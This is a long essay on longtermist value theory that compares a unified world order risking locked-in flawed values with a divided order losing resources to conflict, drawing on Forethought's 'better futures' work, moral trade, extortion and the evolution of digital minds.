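They give extinction a value of 0 and the *best feasible future* a value of 1. The best feasible future is about as good as the best one in 10,000 of the ways things could realistically go. They value any other future by finding an equally good gamble between these two. If a guaranteed future is as good as a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction, it is worth 0.3. They call a future *mostly great* if it is worth more than 0.5.

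Most people would probably choose the certainty of *common-sense utopia*, the happy, peaceful world of a hundred billion people described earlier, over a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. That choice implies that common-sense utopia is worth more than 0.1 on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 1. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the argument, acknowledges that its authors share this intuition but concludes that it is mistaken.

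A value close to zero also doesn't imply misery, as Moorhouse cautioned in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*. A future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible one could still be far better than today's world, and its people's joy would be just as real.

### Two flaws that nobody might notice

A happy world could still lose most of its potential value through its treatment of digital beings, who may eventually far outnumber biological people. If the law treats them as ordinary software, their owners can alter or delete them at will. The loss could be large even if they don't suffer, because they might be much worse off than they could have been. Suppose they make up 99% of the population and their lives are a tenth as good as possible, while everyone else's life is perfect. If only total wellbeing counts, this society achieves about 11% of what it could.

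Giving digital beings full rights isn't a safe choice either. If they can vote and multiply faster than people, they could soon control the government. On a moral view that places special importance on human values, almost everything worthwhile might then disappear. Forethought's *better futures*, the collection that includes the essay, adds that designers could make digital minds that never complain. Such minds would not protest, which is how past victims of discrimination often won their rights.

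The other example is a mistake about what makes a life go well. Philosophers have three main accounts of wellbeing. *Hedonism* counts only good and bad experiences, *preference-satisfactionism* counts getting what you want, and *objective list* theories also count things such as knowledge and friendship. Today the three have mostly the same practical implications, because health, money and education improve wellbeing under all of them.

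A civilisation that could design minds might have to choose between filling the galaxies with "happiness machines", which feel constant bliss but have no friends, projects or freedom, and filling them with artists and scientists who live full, difficult lives. Choosing the machines would lose almost everything of value if an objective list theory is correct. But if hedonism is correct, the artists and scientists would use resources that could have supported far more bliss.

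An order that was unsure which account was right could give each a third of its resources and be fairly sure of getting a third of the value. This works less well when there are more questions to answer. Moorhouse and MacAskill list about a dozen, including how many people should exist, how much happiness makes up for suffering, and whether a good society needs variety. If each of twelve questions had three possible answers, there would be 531,441 combinations, and dividing resources equally among them would give the right one about two millionths of the total.

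### Value as a product

Moorhouse and MacAskill use a simple model of this, in which the value of the future is the product of several factors. These might include how well society treats digital beings and how well it understands wellbeing. If the factors are 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, they average 0.78, but their product is only 0.021 because the 0.03 removes nearly all the value.

They then suppose that each factor is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, independently of the others. Each factor averages 0.5, so the product of *N* factors averages 0.5^*N*. With five factors, this is 1/32, or about 0.03. The table shows the rest of the distribution.

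| Position among possible futures | Product of five factors | Share of the best feasible future |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.009 | 1.5% |
| Average | 0.031 | 4.9% |
| 75th percentile | 0.034 | 5.4% |
| 99.9th percentile | 0.48 | 74% |
| 99.99th percentile | 0.64 | 100% |

Even a future better than three-quarters of the others is only about a twentieth as good as the best feasible one. About one future in 160 is mostly great. (Moorhouse and MacAskill use the 99.9th percentile as the best feasible future in this example but define it elsewhere as the 99.99th. The last column uses the 99.99th.)

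Conflict can be one of the factors in the model. A divided order that wastes 5% of its resources multiplies the value of its future by 0.95. A serious mistake about digital beings might multiply it by 0.1, and conflict would have to waste 90% of resources to do as much damage. Even a typical factor multiplies value by about 0.37 (the geometric mean), roughly what would remain after a society lost 5% of its resources twenty times in a row.

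The best argument that lock-in risk outweighs the savings from avoiding conflict is that conflict reduces the resources a civilisation has to work with, while a fixed mistake about values can ruin nearly everything it makes with them. The probability of that mistake still matters, as the break-even formula shows.

### Why linear views lose so much

On a linear view, doubling the resources used well makes the future twice as good, so a great future has to be enormous. A perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would be worth one 20-billionth as much as one that filled every reachable galaxy. A unified order could therefore lose nearly all of the future's potential value by forbidding people to settle other galaxies.

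Some uses of a star may be far better than others, so settling every galaxy isn't enough. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that value per unit of resources is probably *fat-tailed*, meaning that a few extreme cases are far larger than the rest. Wealth is distributed this way, unlike height, where an average man is nearly 90% as tall as one taller than all but one in 10,000.

Suppose that the value a society gets from a star rises tenfold with each standard deviation above the median. The best society in 10,000 then gets about 5,200 times as much as the median one. A society better than 97.7% of the others gets a hundred times the median, but only 2% of what the best one gets. If value doubled with each standard deviation instead, the same society would get 30% of what the best one gets, and the median society 8%.

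The evidence for a fat tail is suggestive at most. In one survey, more than half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy, although Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect he was exaggerating. They also point out that human brains are all very similar, so other kinds of mind might be capable of much better experiences.

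They add that uncertainty is enough for their argument, because anyone unsure whether the tail is fat should have an expected distribution with a fat tail. That is true of the distribution, but it doesn't determine how much a flawed order loses. Suppose the median use of a star is equally likely to be worth 80% of the best use or almost nothing. If the best use is equally valuable in both cases, the median use is worth about 40% of it on average.

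Linear views also rank a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, far above a guarantee of common-sense utopia. Many people find this hard to accept, which is one reason to consider views on which value has a limit.

### When a limit on value helps

A bounded view doesn't automatically make flawed futures acceptable. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, including any distant aliens, then human civilisation is probably a tiny part of the total. Changes that small affect value at an almost constant rate, so the view is nearly linear in practice.

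The limit has to apply to the difference our own civilisation makes, and to be low enough for us to get near it. The result then depends on how the view combines good and bad things.

Some views total the good and the bad separately, apply a limit to each total, and then combine the results. Suppose that one star system full of good lives gets halfway to the upper limit, and one full of equally bad lives gets halfway to the lower limit. A civilisation with 10^22 stars that is good everywhere except at one star would then lose about half its value because of that star.

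On a view like this, the resources a conflict uses up matter much less than any lasting misery it causes. Burning 5% of the stars as fuel would sacrifice almost no value, because the rest would still get very close to the upper limit. A war that left one star system permanently full of misery would eliminate half of the total value, and so would a unified order that tolerated the same amount of misery anywhere.

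Other views weigh good and bad things jointly, by subtracting the bad from the good and applying the limit to what remains. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a mixed future, with 10 units of good and 1 of bad, to a pure one, with 5 units of good and none of bad. Suppose a quantity *x* has value *x*/(1 + *x*), with a minus sign if it is bad. A joint view then values the mixed future at 9/10, or 0.9, and the pure one at 5/6, or about 0.83. A separate view also values the pure future at 5/6, but values the mixed one at 10/11 − 1/2, or about 0.41.

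A joint view with a low limit is therefore the kind of view under which a badly flawed order can lose little value, but it has a problem. If a million galaxies of misery exactly cancelled some larger number of happy galaxies, adding a single common-sense utopia around one more star could raise the total from 0 to mostly great, which seems absurd.

A commenter on the summary proposed avoiding this by multiplying average wellbeing by a number that grows ever more slowly with population. Adding one more star of happy people would then barely change the total. MacAskill agreed that the proposal solved this problem, but replied that the view still had to ignore aliens and would probably make near-term extinction look very good. The commenter agreed that these were important weaknesses.

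A joint view with a low limit shrinks the loss from flawed lock-in, but it may shrink the loss from conflict even more. Suppose the whole endowment is 1,000 units, value is again *x*/(1 + *x*), and a flawed order uses 1% of the endowment well and the rest for nothing good or bad. The flaw reduces value by 99% on a linear view, but by only 9% on the bounded one. Losing 5% of the endowment to weapons reduces value on the bounded view by only about 0.005%, since 950 units are almost as good as 1,000.

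It therefore matters a great deal whether 5% conflict waste means a steady loss or a small chance of destroying everything. The table gives the break-even probability of the flaw for each case.

| View | A certain loss of 5% | A 5% chance of losing everything |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| Bounded, joint | 0.06% | 56% |

On the bounded view, unifying to save money on weapons is almost never worth the risk of locking in flawed values, but unifying to prevent a war that nobody survives could be worth it even if that risk were more than 50%, because the flawed order would still keep most of the value.

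Someone who is unsure which view is right might average the values that the views assign. In one example, Moorhouse and MacAskill give a linear view and two bounded views equal weight. Common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on the linear view and 0.8 on each of the bounded views, so its average value is about 0.53.

They think this method is arbitrary because it assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on every view, and they prefer methods that give linear views more weight. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe we could affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under this method, that discovery would have cut the linear view's influence on any decision of a given size by a factor of a billion.

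The choice of method can reverse a decision. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a safe option with a risky one. The safe option has a 90% chance of common-sense utopia. The risky one has a 70% chance of a near-best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia. One method strongly favours the safe option, another slightly favours it, and a third strongly favours the risky one.

### Are the factors independent?

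The factors are likely to rise and fall together. A society that thinks carefully about digital minds will probably think carefully about wellbeing too, and a dictator who ignores arguments about one is unlikely to listen to arguments about the other.

If all five factors are always equal, the average future in the model is worth 1/6, or about 0.17, instead of 0.03. The average of each factor is unchanged, but high values now occur together, so a low value on one factor no longer cancels out high values on the others.

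In an Effective Altruism Forum comment collected in *All of CarlShulman's Comments + Replies*, Carl Shulman argues that if value depends on a great many separate factors, getting one right still leaves a future that fails on the others. With a hundred factors, the average future is worth about one part in 10^30, and perfecting one factor only doubles that. Shulman thinks far more is at stake in worlds where people would tend to get things right. In those worlds, preventing a disastrous interruption, such as a "nasty whimsical permanent dictatorship", would be very valuable.

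MacAskill replied that five factors are very different from a hundred, and that people might also improve several factors at once. He accepted Shulman's argument in worlds where people tend to converge on good values, but rejected it where success is easy only because value has a low limit, since we would then have to compare the stakes across moral views.

The more strongly someone believes that nearly every future fails anyway, the less value they should expect a bad lock-in to destroy. Suppose the world is equally likely to be fragile, with an average value of 0.03, or robust, with an average value of 0.8. A lock-in that destroys everything would then lose 0.415 on average, and about 96% of that loss comes from the robust case.

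### Compared with what?

The best feasible future is also a demanding baseline because we may fall far short of it anyway. Forethought reports that MacAskill once expected the future, if we survive, to achieve less than 1% of what it could. He later raised this to nearly 10%, then settled on 5–10%. If he is right, an order that locked in flawed values and achieved 20% of the best feasible future would lose four-fifths of what was possible, but would still be at least twice as good as what we should expect.

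A reader in the discussion thread questioned whether anyone should aim for the best feasible future. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare reaching it to sailing to a small, distant island. The reader instead pictured society as a ship already moving through better and worse waters. Since the crew will probably miss the island, they might do better to improve the ship and look for the best waters they can reliably reach. On this view, lock-in is bad mainly because it stops the ship, and stopping somewhere very good might be acceptable.

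The narrow target is also a problem for a divided order. Suppose a divided order would achieve 7% of the value of the best feasible future, then lose 5% of that value to conflict. A unified order that achieved the best feasible future when it succeeded and nothing of value when it failed could then have about a 93% chance of failing and still do equally well.

This comparison is biased against division, because a real unified order with no obvious flaw would probably also miss most of the possible value. If it too achieved 7%, and a flawed lock-in achieved nothing, the break-even probability would return to 5%, because the difficulty of reaching a great future would affect both orders equally and cancel out.

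The claim that the target is narrow also assumes that future people will try no harder than people today to find out what is best and bring it about. If they made a serious effort, either order might turn out much better than it does in the model.

### Three kinds of flawed order

The product model cannot represent a future worse than extinction. If every factor lies between 0 and 1, so does the product, however cruel the society. One critic of the series called this omission a major mistake, and gave examples such as spreading suffering wildlife across the universe or punishing wrongdoers excessively. In the discussion thread, Moorhouse agreed that the series leaves out negative futures. He said he and MacAskill left them out to keep the argument focused, and that they don't think such futures are very unlikely or safe to ignore.

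To repair the model, it makes more sense to calculate the good as a product and then subtract the suffering. Letting the factors become negative wouldn't work, because two negative factors multiply to a positive number, so a society that was both cruel and deluded would count as good.

We can therefore distinguish flawed orders by what they leave behind:

- A mildly mistaken order settles the galaxies and gets most things right. If it scores 0.9 on each of five factors, it keeps 0.9^5, or 59%, of the value.
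- An order that serves a faction's comfort gives its rulers and their friends wonderful lives around one star, and leaves the rest of the universe empty. It harms nobody, so its value might be similar to that of common-sense utopia, which Moorhouse and MacAskill put at 0.0001 on a linear view and 0.8 on a bounded one.
- An order that produces suffering uses the endowment for something terrible, such as vast numbers of digital minds in pain. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the worst feasible future a value of −1 on two of their views. On the third, which limits how good the future can be but not how bad, they give it −10,000.

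They chose these values for illustration. The table below uses them to find the break-even probability when conflict would cost a divided order 5% of its value and its future would otherwise be perfect. (For the bounded views, this means a 5% chance of losing everything, since a steady expense would cost them much less.)

| Flawed order | Value that remains (*r*) | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
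| Mildly mistaken | 0.59 | 12% |
| Serves a faction's comfort, bounded view | 0.8 | 25% |
| Serves a faction's comfort, linear view | 0.0001 | 5% |
| Produces suffering, value of −1 | −1 | 2.5% |
| Produces suffering, no limit on how bad | −10,000 | 0.0005% |

If a flaw in the fixed values would do less harm than the conflict that unification prevents, unification is worthwhile even when the flaw is certain. For example, someone who values a mildly mistaken unified order at 0.96 and a divided order at 0.95 should prefer the unified one.

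A tiny chance of vast suffering can decide the comparison. Suppose that 90% of flawed lock-ins are mildly mistaken, 9% serve a faction's comfort and are worth almost nothing, and 1% produce suffering. If those that produce suffering are valued at −1, the break-even probability is about 10%. If they are valued at −10,000, it falls to about 0.05%, even though 99% of flawed lock-ins are no worse than extinction.

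But the same view makes a divided order look dangerous too, because one of its powers could fill its territory with suffering, or threaten to do so to extract concessions. If the worst future has a value of −10,000, a chance of it greater than about one in 10,000 outweighs even the prospect of a perfect future. Anyone who rejects unification on these grounds would need to be extremely confident that independent powers were safer, or else conclude that extinction would be better than either order.

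## Would a divided future have better values?

If good values are rare, people with bad values will own most of a divided universe too. This possibility is usually missing from the argument that lock-in risk outweighs the savings from avoiding conflict, which compares a flawed unified order with a divided order that does well.

Suppose people with good values hold a tenth of all power, and everyone else would do nothing worthwhile with their resources. If civilisation stays divided, those with good values get a tenth of the endowment, minus what they lose to conflict. If a single order takes everything, there is some probability *s* that people with good values run it and use the whole endowment well. Otherwise the endowment produces nothing of value.

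On a linear view, a 10% chance of everything is worth as much as a guaranteed tenth. If *s* is also a tenth, unified and divided futures differ only in conflict waste, so unification is better. This holds even if unification going badly would mean losing everything, because bad values would have controlled nine-tenths of a divided endowment anyway.

If *g* is the share of power that people with good values hold, unification is better when

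*s* > *g* × (1 − *w*)

If *g* and conflict waste are both 10%, the break-even *s* is 9%. In the earlier formula, *q* is then 0.1 and *p\** is 91%, so someone could be fairly sure that a unified order would lock in flawed values and still have reason to prefer it.

This *parity argument* is the reference's own derivation. It extends a point about the builders and spreaders who race for the galaxies. Even if they split the galaxies evenly and wasted nothing, the result could be only half as good as one in which the builders owned everything.

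The argument also holds when values are good to different degrees. If three equal powers would get 100%, 40% and 10% of the possible value from whatever they own, a fair lottery for the whole endowment yields 50% of the possible value on average. Dividing the endowment equally among them yields the same 50%, minus whatever is lost to conflict.

The argument for unification depends on the average outcome being positive. Suppose a universe governed entirely by good values is worth 1, and one governed entirely by bad values is worth −0.2 because they produce suffering. A lottery with a 10% chance of good values is then worth −0.08. Dividing the universe in the same proportions, with 10% of resources wasted on conflict, is worth −0.072. Division is better here only because conflict destroys resources that would do more harm than good, and by that reasoning extinction would be better than either.

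### Does power favour worse rulers?

Parity fails if people with good values are less likely to win supreme power than to hold on to territory. Suppose ten equal powers fight until one rules. Nine are ruthless, and each of them is twice as likely to win as the tenth, which is decent. The decent power then has a 1 in 19 chance of winning, or about 5%, which is well below the 9% it would get from division.

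But ruthlessness also helps in a divided world. If the ruthless powers gradually took half of the decent power's territory, the decent power would have 4.5% left after waste, and the lottery would again be slightly better. For division to be better, ruthlessness must therefore be a greater advantage in the contest for supreme power than in the contest for land. This could happen if a ruthless faction can seize everything on Earth before the first ships leave, while established colonies are easy to defend.

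Nobody seems to have measured this difference. The earlier reasons for expecting dictators to be unusually cruel suggest that a seizure of power is worse than a fair lottery. Members of a negotiated union could instead agree that each will govern a tenth of the galaxies under a common law. People with good values would then get their tenth without a gamble and with little waste.

Winning might also change the winner's priorities. Forethought considers the argument that selfish desires are easy to satisfy, so a ruler who owned galaxies would use nearly all of them to do good, even if their wish to do so were weak. If that were right, *s* could be high no matter who took power.

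The evidence from today's rich is discouraging. The world's billionaires own around $16 trillion, which would earn about $800 billion a year at a 5% return, but they give away about $50 billion a year. Some selfish desires also have no natural limit. A ruler might want to collect galaxies, for example, or build ever more shrines to himself.

A global dictator could ask a superintelligent adviser what was truly best. Forethought doubts that he would discover good values and act on them, though a surprising number of people who read its drafts expected even a dictator to do so. It doubts this partly because politicians today choose advisers who share their worldview and ask them how to carry it out. A dictator who learned that his wiser self would hold very different values might decide that he didn't want to become that person.

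People might also reflect sincerely and still end up with very different values. Two people who set out from the same spot will be close together after ten metres, whichever way they walk, but after a hundred miles even a small difference in direction will leave them far apart. According to Forethought, today's broad agreement on goods such as health and wealth may be like the first ten metres.

Slow competition might favour good values. People who care about future generations save more than people who mainly want to consume now, so their share of wealth could grow. If a group with a tenth of the world's wealth grew its wealth at 3% a year and everyone else's grew at 2%, the group would own half after about 225 years. Forethought treats this as a weak reason for hope, because patient people can be selfish or fanatical, and the most important decisions might come before their share has grown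 much. The same process could also happen in the markets of a unified order, so it isn't clearly an argument for division.

### Spreading the risk

Parity also depends on the value of the future being linear in the share of the endowment that people use well. Suppose instead that value is the square root of that share. In the original example, the good tenth keeps 9% of the endowment after waste, and the square root of 0.09 is 0.3. The lottery still has a 10% chance of being worth 1, so its expected value is 0.1. Division is now three times as good as the lottery, and the break-even *s* rises from 9% to 30%.

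This is because the first tenth of the endowment accounts for nearly a third of the total value, and division ensures that good values get most of it. The effect is stronger on a bounded view with a low limit.

Division offers less protection if all the powers make the same mistakes. Suppose people with good values are equally likely to hold a fifth of all power or not to exist at all. Their average share is still a tenth, but division is now worth 0.21 instead of 0.3, while the lottery is still worth 0.1.

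Division also guarantees the worst values a share of the future. Suppose that people who want to create suffering also hold a tenth of all power, that the harm they do also grows with the square root of their share, and that harm counts ten times as much as good. Division is then worth 0.3 − 3, or −2.7, and the lottery is worth 0.1 − 1, or −0.9. A small share of the universe is enough for most of the harm as well as most of the good, so a view that counts good and bad separately can favour unification for the same reason it favoured division before.

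### Moral trade

People with good values might get more than their share through *moral trade*, an exchange between parties with different values that leaves each better off by its own values. In an example from Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, so she agrees to stop littering if he starts to recycle.

A minority can get most of what it wants if nobody else cares much about the same things. A multi-millionaire obsessed with Roman coins showing Julius Caesar could end up owning most of them with only a tiny fraction of the world's money. Similarly, most people might be content with a pleasant society in the Milky Way, while a few total utilitarians (who want as much wellbeing as possible) want to fill the universe with happy lives. If the majority kept our galaxy and the utilitarians took the other 20 billion or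 so galaxies, both groups would get nearly everything they wanted.

Two groups with different values can sometimes benefit from the same resources. For example, people who value only bliss and people who mainly value wisdom could build a society of beings who are both very happy and very wise. Each group might prefer this to having half the resources for itself.

Moral trade can therefore raise the value of a divided order far above *g*. Suppose the powers with good values own a tenth of the territory and give a fifth of their share to the other powers, who agree in return to treat their digital workers much better. If this makes each galaxy the other powers own worth 24% of what a good owner would have achieved, the total is 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.24, or about 0.3. If conflict wastes 10% of that, division is worth about 0.27, so a takeover would need at least a 27% chance of putting good values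 in charge to match it.

Forethought thinks deals like this may become much easier. Superintelligent negotiators could spend vast amounts of time looking for them, and advanced technology might make contracts impossible to break. Moving goods between galaxies would take a lot of resources, so the parties would probably do most of their trading before anyone settled distant space, by exchanging claims to it.

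But trade helps least where the parity argument is strongest. If two groups both want as many resources as possible and each has a very particular use for them, neither can gain much except by taking from the other. Groups with similar values can gain the least from trade. If Annie and Bob both want to fill the universe with worship, but of different gods, they have less to offer each other than either could offer Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment.

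How much the good minority can get through trade also depends on how many others want distant galaxies. Few people today care what happens to those galaxies, so the people who do might get them by giving up little in return. Forethought guesses very roughly that altruists' share of the people whose desires grow in proportion to resources is about ten times their share of the whole population. If one person in a hundred were an altruist, altruists would make up about a tenth of that group.

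People could demand more for their claims to future resources as they get richer. Someone poor might sell a claim to a billion galaxies for a comfortable life, but once everyone is comfortable, the remaining desires are hard to satisfy. An early bargain could therefore be much better for good values than a late one.

Trade requires several parties with bargaining power, but not a divided order. A federation that enforced contracts might achieve the full 0.3 without any conflict waste. A dictator would have nobody to trade with, and a small ruling group might not contain anyone with the right values. If one person in a thousand has those values, a group of 1,000 randomly chosen rulers has a 63% chance of including at least one, but a group of ten has only a 1% chance. The expected share of power held by people with the right values is the same either way, but the smaller group will usually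 have no such person to make the deals.

A democratic unified order could also ban what the minority wants most. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* points out that most rich countries have criminalised MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which a hedonist might think are among the best things money can buy. A future majority could similarly outlaw the most valuable experiences in the universe because they seemed strange or distasteful. In a divided order, at least one power might allow them.

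### Extortion

Bargaining also lets people profit from threats. Suppose Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. She can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless he hands over some of his resources. Whether he gives in or refuses, the result is worse by his values than if she had never existed.

People with good values may be less willing to make such threats themselves, so they could lose most of what they own even if nobody carried out a threat. If extortion took half of the good tenth's resources in the original example, division would be worth only 4.5%.

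Threats that people do carry out could be far worse. Forethought considers a case in which carried-out threats use 1% of all resources in the most harmful way possible. If good and bad count equally, this lowers the value of an otherwise perfect future by two percentage points. If bad counts a hundred times as much as good, the same threats make that future worse than extinction. If trade had raised the value of a divided order to 0.27, these threats would lower it to about 0.26 in the first case and about −0.73 in the second.

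The table gives Forethought's conclusions about whether trade would lead to a mostly great future.

| Moral view | If people carry out some threats | If nobody does |
|---|---|---|
| Value has an upper limit, and good and bad count jointly and about equally | Likely | Likely |
| The same, but bad counts far more | Unlikely | Likely |
| Value has an upper limit, and good and bad count separately | Unlikely | Likely |
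| Linear | Only if other groups' values are unusually compatible | Only if other groups' values are unusually compatible |
| Linear, but bad counts far more | Unlikely | Only if other groups' values are unusually compatible |

Division is therefore most attractive on bounded views, but on most of those views its appeal depends on preventing threats. A unified order could try to ban threats by law. Existing laws punish threats of violence, but they let Bob ask Alice for money because he will be sad without it, even if that upsets her. Forethought suspects that it would be hard to write a rule that banned every harmful threat and still allowed ordinary bargaining, and hard to get everyone to accept it. So extortion could continue under a single government, especially one that left its regions a lot of freedom.

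### Do rivals correct each other?

So far, we have held *g* fixed. A divided order would look better if its members learned from one another, so that good values spread after the division.

Many societies have changed their morals under outside pressure. Britain pushed many other countries to end slavery and the slave trade. Germany and Japan adopted democratic values after losing the Second World War. In 1890, after intense pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Forethought cites these cases as evidence that people often agree because conforming benefits them.

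Neighbouring societies can correct each other's values, but the more powerful society tends to do the correcting. Conquerors, for example, have often imposed their religions. If Germany had won the Second World War, similar pressure might have spread authoritarian values, and people raised with those values might have seen this as moral progress.

There may be better explanations for the spread of liberal values. The World Values Survey, which compares attitudes across countries, finds that people put more weight on self-expression as their societies become industrial and then post-industrial. If liberal societies spread because they were more productive, competition between countries helped to improve the world's values. But competition might stop having this effect once machines do all the work, because a government would no longer need educated and willing citizens to keep up with its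 rivals.

Rivalry between countries has done little for animals, which can't protest or organise. There were no factory farms in 1900, but by 2025 they were killing more than 70 billion land animals a year, even though the world had nearly 200 independent countries. Rivalry might do no more for digital minds that never complain.

Assadi cites a different worry about ending competition, Hanson's suggestion that a world government might *rot*. Living things age, and legal systems, software and firms also seem to get worse over time. New firms can replace declining ones, but a world government would have no rivals to replace it. If its performance fell by 1% every thousand years, it would be at 37% of its original level after 100,000 years and almost zero after a million.

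Institutional decay weakens the case for unification more than it strengthens the case that the risk of lock-in outweighs the conflict savings. A government that has become bad at everything probably can't enforce its founders' mistakes for a billion years. Assadi observes that a world government might break up after a million years, a tiny part of the time left before Earth becomes uninhabitable. An institution that could restart tested copies of its original officials might not decay at all, but then its flaws would last too.

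Hanson also thinks a world government could arrive without anyone deciding to create one. In his view, national elites are merging into a global elite that increasingly agrees about policy, and this could gradually become a kind of government. Assadi gives the example of very different countries adopting similar rules on human cloning. If policies keep converging, the world could lose the benefits of experimentation even while it still has many separate states.

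### When competition erodes values

The main reason to doubt that rivalry improves values is Assadi's *evolutionary future*, in which competition leads to a world that almost no one would have chosen. This could happen because competition settles into a stable pattern that nobody can escape, or because it changes what people want. In the second case, even if people later managed to stop competing, they would choose according to values that competition had shaped.

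Digital minds could change especially fast, because others can edit and copy them. Suppose one mind in a million belongs to a type that copies itself 0.1% faster per generation than the rest. That type would make up half the population after about 13,800 generations. This would take around 345,000 years with human generations of 25 years, but only 38 years if each generation lasted a day.

Digital minds might lose whatever doesn't help them compete, just as whales and dolphins lost their feet because they no longer needed them. In *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, a Hear This Idea interview about his paper, Assadi mentions an interest in music as a possible example. He also discusses Bostrom's more extreme suggestion that consciousness could disappear if it added nothing to a mind's work.

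This is hard to imagine today, because competition seems to leave people a lot of freedom. Countries restrict nuclear power even where it would make them richer, and people choose to have few children. Hanson calls our period a *dreamtime*, when economic growth has outpaced population growth and people can have beliefs and habits that don't help them survive. A poor fisherman who is wrong about where the fish are won't survive long, but most people can be wrong about foreign politics without suffering for it.

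The dreamtime could end if growth slows. The laws of nature are fixed, so there is probably a best way to do most things, and technology will improve more slowly as people approach it. Digital minds could then multiply until each had barely enough to live on. Slower technological change would also give selection more time to work. Today, a practice that succeeds with one generation of technology may be useless with the next, so it rarely has time to spread everywhere.

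Assadi names three safeguards. A world government and strong coordination would both restrain competition, while a strong defensive advantage would let each power ignore its rivals, even if they became much richer. Distance gave the people of the Andaman Islands in the Indian Ocean similar protection until ships could reach them. They kept hunting and gathering while farmers replaced hunter-gatherers across the continents. Distance might eventually protect whole groups of galaxies in the same way, since the expansion of the universe will cut them off from each other in tens of billions of years.

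Assadi's formula uses guesses about these safeguards to calculate a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future. If there is an 80% chance of no world government, a 60% chance that coordination then fails, and a 50% chance that there is no strong defensive advantage either, the bound is 24%. The true probability could be higher, because a weak or careless world government might let competition continue. If the three probabilities were equal, each would have to be about 21% or less for the bound to be below 1%. Assadi adds that the bound should be multiplied by the chance that people neither die out nor lose control to AI first. A 20% chance of such a disaster would reduce the bound from 24% to about 19%.

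A divided order has no world government by definition, so the first probability is 100%. With the same figures for the other two, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least 30%. If such a future were worth nothing, the value of division in the original example would fall from 9% to 6.3% or less. But a future that almost nobody chose might still have considerable value.

Competition in space may also be less damaging than competition among digital workers. The builders described earlier can match the spreaders' speed and still keep their values until the race ends. After that, they would have to rely mainly on a defensive advantage for protection, and each power could use its laws to stop the minds inside its borders from competing in harmful ways.

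### Many separate lock-ins

The same defences would also protect bad values. A power that nobody could invade might use loyal AI to prevent change at home, just as a world government could. Its neighbours might show a better way to live, but its rulers could ignore them.

A divided order can therefore keep learning only if at least some of its members stay open to argument and are close enough to influence the others. If ten powers all fixed their values before setting off for different galaxies, division would only preserve the mix of values they left with.

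In the earlier example, a flawed order had a 0.1% chance each century of making its flaw permanent and a 0.3% chance of correcting it for good, which gives it a 75% chance of eventual correction. If good examples abroad double the chance of correction each century, the eventual chance rises to about 86%. After a 10% loss to conflict, a divided order is then worth 0.77, slightly more than the unified order's 0.75.

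But neighbours can also make a government more eager to shut out new ideas, as communist Albania and North Korea did. If fear of foreign influence doubled the chance of permanent error as well, the chance of eventual correction would return to 75% and the divided order would be worth 0.68. Whether rivals help each other improve depends on which effect is larger, and both have occurred in the past.

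### Is a large holding worth more than several small ones?

All the calculations so far assume that ten separate tenths of the endowment contain as much usable energy as the whole, but physics gives some reason to doubt this.

A computer that corrects its errors has to erase information, and the disorder this creates (its *entropy*) has to go somewhere. One proposal is that advanced civilisations might wait until the universe is much colder, because they could then perform about 10^30 times as many of these operations. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) replied in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* that civilisations don't need to wait. The universe already contains vast reservoirs that can absorb more entropy, and civilisations can use each bit of negentropy (unused room for entropy) to erase one bit of error.

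According to *Replacing Anthropy with entropy* (2008), a black hole with the mass of 100 million Suns has about 20,000 times as much entropy as all the background radiation in the observable universe. *Biocosmology* (2022) explains that a black hole's entropy grows with the square of its mass, so doubling the mass quadruples the entropy.

The political application of this result is this reference's own inference. If usable negentropy also grows with the square of the mass that someone can gather into one black hole, then *n* equal holdings would each yield 1/*n*² of the pooled total, or 1/*n* together. Ten powers that kept equal shares of matter apart would lose 90% of what they could have had together, even if they never fought.

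This would change the parity argument a lot. A good tenth that lost 10% of its mass to conflict would have 9% of the total mass but only 0.81% of the total negentropy. On a linear view, unification would be better if it had even a 1% chance of putting good values in charge. If value grew with the square root of negentropy instead, the benefits of pooling and spreading the risk would cancel exactly, and the break-even *s* would return to 9%.

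There are several reasons not to rely on this. When two black holes of similar mass merge, they typically radiate away around 10% of their mass as gravitational waves, so two equal holes would gain 62% in entropy by merging instead of 100%. A civilisation might avoid some of this loss by feeding loose matter into one large hole, but it isn't clear that it could use all of the hole's capacity. *Replacing Anthropy with entropy* raises the objection that a black hole's entropy may not be accessible until the hole evaporates. For the large holes at the centres of galaxies, evaporation takes far longer than the present age of the universe.

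Distance also limits pooling. The expansion of space is pulling the 20 billion galaxies apart, so nobody could gather all their matter into one place, and most of the possible gain lies within each group of galaxies. If every power owned whole groups, dividing the endowment among them would lose little of this gain. Even within a group, the gain from the square law depends on the number of separate black holes, not the number of owners, so rivals could share one large hole if each trusted the others not to seize it.

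## Can conflict be reduced without a single ruler?

So far, the comparison has been between a single authority and powers that agree on nothing. Real powers would have other options. For example, they could agree to forbid attacks and wasteful racing but let each member use its own resources however it liked.

Reducing conflict without a single ruler would mean separating authority over force from authority over values. A body with authority over force can stop one party from invading another or seizing its territory, while one with authority over values can also decide how people live, which minds have rights and what the galaxies are used for. Conflict wastes resources mainly because no one has authority over force, but locking in flawed values does most of its damage through authority over values.

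An enforcer strong enough to stop every attack would be a singleton by Bostrom's definition, even if it did nothing else. Limited agreements therefore range from a few promises among equals to a unified order that only stops attacks.

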